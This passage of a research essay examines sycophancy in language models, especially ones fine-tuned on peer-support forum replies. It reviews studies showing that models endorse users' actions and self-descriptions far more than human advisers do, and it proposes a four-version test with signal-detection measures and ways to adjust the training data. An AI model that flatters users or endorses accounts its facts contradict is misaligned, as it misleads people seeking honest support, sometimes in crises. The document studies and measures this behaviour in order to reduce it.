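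The gaps average about 47 percentage points, which the paper's abstract gives as "47% more". The final version, *ELEPHANT* (2026), covers eleven models and reports a gap of 45 percentage points, for general advice and for accounts of clear wrongdoing. These averages are a poor measure of endorsement because much of the gap comes from hedging and sympathy. Accepting the user's assumptions is the closest of the four behaviors to endorsement, and it shows the smallest gap. Human writers accepted the assumptions 60% of the time, no doubt often rightly, so a model that matched them would still accept most of users' assumptions.

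The figure for reassurance has another problem. *FIGS* (2026), a newer test of sycophancy, points out that ELEPHANT's validation score counts any acknowledgement of feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent answer. In one check, the validation score flagged both of the GPT-5.6-Luna replies being compared, and only the score for accepting the user's framing differed between them. In another, replies written to score as low as possible passed ELEPHANT, but most were too cold to meet the newer test's standard for validation. Training a model towards the human figure of 22% could therefore make it colder without making it more willing to disagree.

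A direct answer can also endorse the asker's view without making that obvious. *Social Sycophancy* gives as a good example a human answer that told someone to leave a partner they no longer believed. The answer doesn't hedge and may well be right, but it is based on one person's account of the other.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured endorsement more directly. They calculated how often answers affirmed what the user had done, counting only answers that explicitly affirmed or rejected it. Human answers affirmed it 39% of the time. The average across eleven models was 47 percentage points higher, or about 86%.

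Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a later version under the same title in Science. Its abstract reports that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often". The 49 is presumably in percentage points, because The Decoder reports that the chart in that version shows models between 38 and 55 points above the human figure. A relative increase of 49% on the human figure of 39% would give only 58%. Mistral-7B had the lowest rate of the models, about 77%. LLUMI started from a model of that family, so it may have endorsed users readily before it was trained on posts from r/SuicideWatch.

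The human answers were top-voted replies on Reddit and advice from professional columnists. Votes helped select these answers, yet they affirmed the user less than half the time, which suggests that popular replies don't always take the user's side. But columnists are paid to judge, and people who ask for advice expect some criticism. Voters on r/SuicideWatch may want a different kind of reply.

The 86% also excludes answers that took no explicit side, so it does not mean that models endorsed the user in 86% of all answers. For the median model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers counted. The researchers report that their findings held when they included implicit approval.

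The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these. The human figure is zero because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict.

*Social Sycophancy* measures errors in both directions because it also includes 2,000 posts whose writers the community had cleared. On average, the models excused 40% to 44% of the people judged to be in the wrong, depending on whether the models could explain their answer or had to give only a verdict. They also blamed about a quarter of the people the community had cleared, which a model that always sided with the poster would not do. When it could give only a verdict, Gemini 1.5 Flash excused just 18% of the people in the wrong but blamed 47% of those in the right.

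These errors in both directions support the warning in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) that models and people often differ in their moral judgements, so a gap between them may have causes other than flattery. The community can also misjudge people. Cheng, Yu and colleagues cite work suggesting that it clears them too readily, and complaints that it is too harsh.

Posts on r/AmITheAsshole also differ somewhat from the self-justifying posts on a support forum. People on r/AmITheAsshole ask whether they were wrong, while a seeker who writes "I owe her nothing" has already decided that they weren't. The models tested in *Social Sycophancy*, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old now, and newer ones may behave differently.

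The RedditESS comparison, which did use mental-health posts, leaves the matter open, because the human comments contained less validation but more affirmation.

### Raters' preferences and training for warmth

If people validate less than assistants do, assistants may have learned to validate from something other than human replies, perhaps from training on raters' preferences.

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng and colleagues examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three public preference datasets. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and hedging than the rejected ones, but did not accept the user's assumptions significantly more often. Raters' choices in these datasets can therefore help explain why assistants sound warm and tentative, but not why they question users so little.

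An experiment gives a stronger reason to distrust raters' judgments. Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people each discuss a real quarrel of their own with a model over eight rounds. One group's model endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial assistants do, and the other group's didn't. Compared with the second group, people in the first rated themselves about one point more in the right on a scale from 1 to 7, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses about 9% higher and trusted the model more.

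A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the model for endorsing users. The person who skipped the hospital visit might give a high rating to a model that made them less likely to apologize. The experiment doesn't show how much any company relied on such ratings or what it did to counteract their effect.

Training a model to be warmer may in itself make it less accurate and more likely to agree with users. In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to write more warmly and compared them with the originals. The warmer models made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when users said they were sad. Because the researchers changed the models' style and then measured the result, this is better evidence of a cause than any comparison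 between assistants and people. But they tested beliefs about facts, not whether a warmer model would also accept statements like "I'm a terrible mother" or "I owe her nothing." A warmer model would probably be more likely to disagree with the mother.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) also links warmth with flattery, though less directly. Across three samples, 877 people read chatbot conversations and rated the chatbot's behaviour. Chatbots that seemed more sycophantic also consistently seemed more empathetic. The scale treats uncritical agreement as one part of sycophancy, alongside obsequiousness and excitement. The link could mean that warm models flatter more, or that readers struggle to tell kindness from flattery.

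Models trained on forums may validate users simply because they were prompted to, and this explanation needs to be ruled out first. Kim and colleagues kept a request for validation in LLUMI's prompt through every round of training, although the same prompt warned against "over-empathizing". Chandra and colleagues also tested each model with a prompt to acknowledge the user's feelings and validate their experience.

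These explanations are compatible. Anthropic's early preference data included pairs ranked by Reddit votes, so an assistant can learn the tastes of Reddit's readers from preference data as well as from the text it imitates. A model might learn the phrase "you don't owe anyone your energy" from a forum, then use it more often because raters prefer it.

### The missing before-and-after measurement

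Researchers could isolate the effect of forum data by measuring how often a model endorses self-descriptions before and after training it on replies from peer-support forums. No published study appears to have done this. Chandra and colleagues tested their models before and after training, but for advice, consistency and emotional tone. Neither Alghamdi and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues measured endorsement.

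In the closest study, *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by fine-tuning models on verdicts from r/AmITheAsshole, a different kind of forum, and by changing the prompt in several ways. For most models, adding a sentence that asked for direct advice, even if critical, worked best. No model with any of these changes beat Gemini 1.5 Flash without them on the main combined measure of accuracy. Training on a community that blames people freely was therefore not an easy fix, although learning to give a verdict is a much narrower task than learning to write a supportive reply.

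Training on peer support could make a model more or less likely to agree with how users describe themselves, and the direction could depend on the kind of self-description. A model might become quicker to reassure a mother who feels guilty and slower to confirm a user's self-diagnosis.

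## Testing a forum-trained model and adjusting its data

After training a model on forum replies, a developer needs to check whether it has become more likely to accept users' descriptions of themselves, including when the facts contradict them. A good test is to change the facts in a post and see whether how the model describes the user changes too. Crowd ratings of empathy don't measure this, and counting how often the model agrees with users isn't enough, because users are often right about themselves.

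### Four versions of each post

Each test situation needs two sets of facts and two closing sentences. For an invented missed birthday dinner, the mild facts might be: "I'd worked a double shift. I texted my sister at four to warn her, fell asleep, and rang to apologise the next morning." The serious facts might be: "I'd promised to bring the cake. I switched my phone off for a nap, just as I did last year, and I still haven't rung her." Adding a self-justifying or a self-critical description to each gives four posts:

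| | "I did nothing wrong." | "I treated her badly." |
|---|---|---|
| Mild facts | Facts support it | Facts contradict it |
| Serious facts | Facts contradict it | Facts support it |

The self-critical sentence should be about this one event. If it were a general claim such as "I ruin everything for my family", the events of a single evening could not support it, so a model that always disputed it would always be right.

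*SWAY* (2026) explains why a test should change only one thing in a post. Calling a model sycophantic is a causal claim that it would have answered differently if the user had taken another stance on the same content. Here the builder can change either the user's stance or the facts and keep the other fixed.

The builder should settle the right answers before running the test. Several people can read the facts of each situation without the closing sentence and say whether the seeker behaved badly, and the builder can drop any situation they disagree on. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that better detectors can't solve the problem until someone specifies where legitimate support ends.

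Using existing posts as test cases would save a lot of writing. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, used 1,000 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, half of them by people the community had found at fault. But the two halves describe different events, so a model may treat them differently for reasons unrelated to fault. Another method is to tell the same dispute from both sides. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for 60 disputes, and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) counts how often a model clears both parties. This method doesn't require a verdict on who was right, but it is little help in testing how a model responds to people who blame themselves.

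### Two scores for each reply

Each reply gets two marks. One records whether it validates the seeker's feelings. The other is one of the four labels from the coding scheme for disagreement, and only "endorses" counts towards the endorsement rate. The main measure is the model's endorsement rate for supported descriptions minus its rate for contradicted ones. The builder should calculate this separately for self-justifying and self-critical descriptions.

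A model that agrees with everyone and a model that comforts everyone each have a gap of zero for both kinds, but they differ in how often they endorse self-critical descriptions.

Emotional validation should stay high in all four versions, since people who behaved badly can still be miserable. *FIGS* shows how a builder who watches only one score can miss a decline in another. It tested assistants in longer conversations, with separate scenarios for sycophancy and for how well they acknowledged what users had shared. Prompting Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first cut its failure rate for sycophancy from 64% to 7% but raised its failure rate for acknowledging users from 5.5% to 42%.

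Lay readers often miss endorsement in a model's replies. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. They scored comfort and endorsement separately and found almost no correlation between them. Of the replies in which two clinically trained raters both saw endorsement, a majority of lay raters noticed it in only 60%. Two language models that judged the replies agreed substantially with the trained raters. A builder can therefore have language models score all the replies and pay clinically trained people to check a sample.

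It is best to use judges from different model families and report each one's results. In Zhang and colleagues' study, scores from a more lenient third judge showed the same effect as the first judge's scores, but it was only about a third as large.

The prompt must also stay the same before and after training. Chi and colleagues found that telling GPT-5.6 to reply as a close friend increased endorsement, while telling it to reply as a therapist reduced it. A builder who tests the starting model as an assistant and the trained one as "a supportive Reddit user" would be measuring the effect of the prompt as well as the effect of training.

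A single reply may also be too short a test for a chatbot. In *FIGS*, 94% of the sycophancy failures came after the assistant's first reply, often because the user had pushed back. Adding a second user message to the test, such as "I really need you on my side here," would catch some of these failures.

### A worked example

Suppose a builder tests 200 self-justifying descriptions that the facts support and 200 that the facts contradict. All the percentages here are invented:

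| | Endorses supported descriptions | Endorses contradicted descriptions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
| After training | 92% | 88% | 4 points |

The gap has fallen by 11 points, but some of that could be chance. If the four percentages came from independent samples, each would have a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the endorsement rate and n is the number of posts. The variances add up:

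```
before, supported       0.85 × 0.15 / 200 = 0.000638
before, contradicted    0.70 × 0.30 / 200 = 0.001050
after, supported        0.92 × 0.08 / 200 = 0.000368
after, contradicted     0.88 × 0.12 / 200 = 0.000528
sum                                         0.002584

standard error = √0.002584     = 0.0508
95% margin     = 1.96 × 0.0508 = 0.0996, about 10 points
```

The true fall could therefore be anywhere from about 1 point to 21. Training probably narrowed the gap, but the builder can't say whether by a little or a lot. Halving the margin would take 800 posts of each kind.

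The samples aren't independent, because both models answer the same posts. A paired analysis calculates the change in the gap for each situation and averages those changes, which usually gives a smaller margin of error.

Neither margin allows for differences between training runs. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on the same data mix three times, changing only the random seed, which controls the randomness in training. They then tested each version on posts whose writers were at fault and had asked for honesty. Endorsement rose by 13 points in one run and by only 6 in another. A builder should train at least three times before attributing a difference of a few points to the data.

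### When the gap hides the harm

A model can become worse even if the gap between how often it endorses supported descriptions and contradicted ones stays the same. If those rates rose from 60% to 80% and from 30% to 50%, the gap would still be 30 points, but the model would tell many more people who had behaved badly that they had done nothing wrong.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in conversations with users played by another language model. They rewarded the model based on the simulated user's emotional state at the end of the conversation. They also varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they weren't to blame, from 0% to 50%. Each ten-point increase in that share raised the model's endorsement of at-fault posters by 3 to 4 percentage points. Without any such users, endorsement stayed close to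 the starting model's 34%.

The trained models also endorsed people who weren't at fault more often, and distinguished them from people who were at fault about as well as before. The models had become more willing to endorse everyone, and explicitly asking to be told if one was wrong did not measurably reduce this effect.

Zhang and colleagues separated these effects with two measures from signal-detection theory. In the formulas, S and C are the endorsement rates for supported and contradicted descriptions, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it:

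```
discrimination   d′ = z(S) − z(C)
bar              c  = −½ × [z(S) + z(C)]
```

A higher d′ means that the model tells the two kinds of description apart better. A lower c means that it endorses more readily.

In the worked example, d′, which measures discrimination, falls from 0.51 to 0.23, and c, which measures the bar for endorsing a description, falls from −0.78 to −1.29. With 200 posts of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about 0.44 for the change in d′ and 0.22 for the change in c, so the bar has clearly dropped, but the apparent loss of discrimination could be due to chance. If d′ had stayed at 0.51 while endorsement of contradicted descriptions rose to 88%, the model would have endorsed 95% of the supported ones. The gap between the two rates would then have been about 7 points, so a lower bar alone could explain about 8 of the 11 points by which the gap narrowed.

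The simplest and most worrying figure is the 18-point rise in endorsement of contradicted descriptions, with a margin of about 8 points. A builder should always report this endorsement rate next to the gap.

### Finding the cause

Suppose the trained model does endorse more contradicted descriptions. The forum's ordinary replies, the votes or the preference pairs could each be responsible. Comparing four models would help to separate them:

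| Model | What it learned from | What a change from the row above suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | No forum replies from the builder | |
| Random replies | SFT on replies chosen at random | Ordinary forum replies have an effect |
| High-scoring replies | SFT on the top replies to the same posts | Selection by votes has an effect |
| Final model | The high-scoring replies, then the preference pairs | The preference pairs have an effect |

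The two SFT models should use the same posts, the same number of examples and the same prompt. Their replies should also have a similar average length, or the builder may mistake an effect of length for an effect of votes. With three random seeds for each trained model, this takes nine training runs, which is feasible for a small model trained with a method such as LoRA.

If endorsement rises after training on random replies, a better way of using votes won't fix it, and the builder needs different replies or another forum. Fine-tuning can also weaken habits that the starting model learned earlier, and training another model on replies from a hobby forum would help check for that. If endorsement rises only after training on the preference pairs, the rejected replies are the first thing to read.

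Neither Chandra and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues made the whole comparison, because neither team trained a model on randomly chosen replies.

The closest experiment concerns misplaced positivity: cheerful replies that dismiss a problem, play it down or offer unrealistic hope. In *Incongruent Positivity*, Almajed and ALdayel (2025) built two training sets of 1,047 examples from replies that human coders had labelled using the EPITOME empathy framework. One set contained replies with no warmth or concern, and the other contained replies with some or a lot. They fine-tuned a Mistral and a Llama model on each set.

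The models trained on the warmer replies played problems down more often. Mistral did so in 62% of its replies to posts asking for advice, and Llama in 53% of its replies to posts about grief and anxiety. The models trained on the cooler replies more often avoided misplaced positivity altogether. Selecting for warmth may therefore teach a model to say "everyone goes through this" to someone who is burned out.

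That result is suggestive at best, because the classifier that labelled the models' replies had a macro-F1 of only 0.52 out of 1. The comparison also leaves out the untuned models, so it can't show whether fine-tuning made misplaced positivity better or worse overall. Playing down a problem also differs from endorsing a self-description, since a reply can dispute "I treated her badly" by minimising it or support "I did nothing wrong" by minimising the sister's hurt.

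A builder should try changing the prompt before changing the data, because it takes very little effort. In *FIGS*, a second prompt calling for both accuracy and proportionate warmth reduced GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures from 27% to 8% without making its replies colder. But the researchers had tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules, and a small forum-trained model may follow it less well than a leading assistant does.

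Changing the data may also help less than expected. *FIGS* cites two studies, one using DPO and the other SFT, in which carefully filtered training data still produced sycophancy, and concludes that no training-stage fix is established yet. The builder should therefore make one change at a time and rerun the four-version test after each.

### Keep replies that ask questions

Selecting replies by likes removes questions, and a model that never asks questions has to guess what a seeker left out. A builder can measure the share of replies that contain a specific question before filtering, then add such replies from the same threads until the share returns to its original level. A question like "How did she look when you said it?" is worth keeping, unlike "What happened?" under a post that has already explained what happened.

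Questions help only if the model receives the answers. LLUMI drafts a single comment for a volunteer to post, so the volunteer would have to continue the conversation. A model could also learn to ask a question whenever a judgement would be awkward. In the four-version test, this would lower endorsement in every version, even where the facts support the seeker.

A fifth version of each post, with almost no facts, would test whether the model asks questions at the right time. If the seeker writes only "I missed my sister's birthday dinner. I did nothing wrong", a question is probably the best reply. If the post already says that the seeker forgot the cake and didn't call, a question is more likely to be a way of avoiding the point.

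Shin, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of AI-assisted Emotional Support Processes*, tried something similar with people. Their Korean support app prompted peer supporters to restate the seeker's situation in their own words and then ask a question. Ten participants found replying less burdensome with these prompts. But people wrote the replies, so the study did not test training a model on questions. Studies that did are hard to find, so this change is best treated as untested.

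### Label disagreement by direction

If a builder keeps more replies that disagree with the poster, thousands of them may be reassurances such as "you don't ruin anything". These could make a model more comforting without making it more willing to question a claim such as "I did nothing wrong". Each reply that disagrees therefore needs a label showing whether it disputes a self-critical or a self-justifying description.

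Useful replies, which dispute a poster's self-justifying description, are likely to be scarce. LLUMI's SFT set had 42,503 examples. Suppose, for illustration, that one post in twenty contained such a description and one in ten replies to those posts disputed it. The set would then hold about 210 useful replies. The builder could repeat them in training or pay experienced peer supporters to write more.

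If most self-justifying posts in the training set are answered with disagreement, the model may learn to dispute the account of anyone who defends themselves, including people describing abuse. For each reply that disputes a seeker's account because the facts contradict it, the training set needs a similar case in which the facts support the seeker and the reply says so. The builder can write these cases the same way as the test posts but must keep the two sets separate.

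The two measures from signal-detection theory can help estimate how much of this work is necessary. If the model still discriminates well and has only lowered its threshold, adding a modest number of replies that dispute self-justifying descriptions might be enough. If its responses no longer depend on the facts, it probably needs the matched cases.

Zhang and colleagues make a related proposal for their own setting, to add simulated users who reward being challenged, but they haven't tested it. They did try penalising endorsement directly, and endorsement fell in some training runs and rose in others.

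### Keep respectful disagreement out of the rejected set

The easiest change is to search the rejected replies for any that kindly dispute a poster's self-justifying description, and remove those pairs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the whole rejected reply less likely, so training on these pairs can discourage the model from disagreeing in this way. But a reply may have been rejected for another reason, such as bad medical advice, and removing the pair discards that lesson too. Removal also doesn't teach the model when to disagree.

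When the facts contradict the seeker, it would be better to use a respectful disagreement as the chosen reply and an equally warm endorsement as the rejected one, so that the model can't succeed just by picking the nicer tone.

Removing examples would do little for a dataset such as COPES, whose rejected replies criticise the seeker only in hostile ways. The builder would instead need to add kind criticism to the chosen replies.

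The judge that scores the final test shouldn't select the training pairs. *FIGS* warns that using its own judge as a filter would teach a model to satisfy that judge's interpretation of the rules, which isn't quite the same as behaving well. Published tests of this change on peer-support data are hard to find.

### Balance the communities

A pooled dataset mostly reflects the forums that supply the most replies. Taking an equal share of the data from each community would prevent one large subreddit from dominating it. Zhang and colleagues' results offer some support for this, since changing only the mix of users changed how readily the model endorsed people. However, their users were simulated, and the model learned from rewards instead of copying replies.

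Chandra and colleagues' results suggest that there is no simple rule for adjusting the data, because similar data can affect different models quite differently. After SFT on COPES, Gemma's advice for posts about trauma and abuse matched the community's 90% better, while Qwen's improved by only 16% on the same group. MediPhi's advice for mood disorders became about 5% less like the community's. The study didn't compare a balanced dataset with an unbalanced one, and it measured advice, not endorsement.

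Giving each forum an equal share of the training data can also do harm. It would give the reassurance in r/OCD more weight than the forum's size would, and a small forum might have so few good replies that the model trains on the same ones repeatedly. It may be safer to limit the share of the largest communities than to increase that of the smallest. The builder should also report test results for each kind of problem, because an average could hide that the model got worse on compulsions while improving on quarrels.

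### Have clinicians review crisis posts

Misjudging a reply matters most in a crisis, and serious posts may also be harder to judge. Almajed and ALdayel's trained annotators agreed closely about misplaced positivity in replies to posts asking for advice (average kappa 0.88), but much less in replies to posts about grief and anxiety (0.31). The grief and anxiety posts weren't necessarily about crises, but replies to people at risk of suicide are unlikely to be easier to judge.

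Clinicians could catch a reply that praises a seeker for stopping a medicine, or one that misses a hint of immediate danger. They might also remove replies about shared experience that seekers value, so an experienced peer supporter should read the same posts and discuss any disagreements with them.

Reading every preference pair would be expensive. At two minutes a pair, LLUMI's 4,390 pairs would take one person nearly 150 hours, and most of that reading would be distressing. A builder with less money could start with the chosen replies to posts that mention suicide, self-harm or medication, because the model learns to copy the chosen replies.

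Studies comparing a model trained on clinician-reviewed forum replies with one trained on unreviewed replies are hard to find. A builder who pays for the review could run that comparison at little extra cost by keeping the unreviewed replies and training a second model on them.
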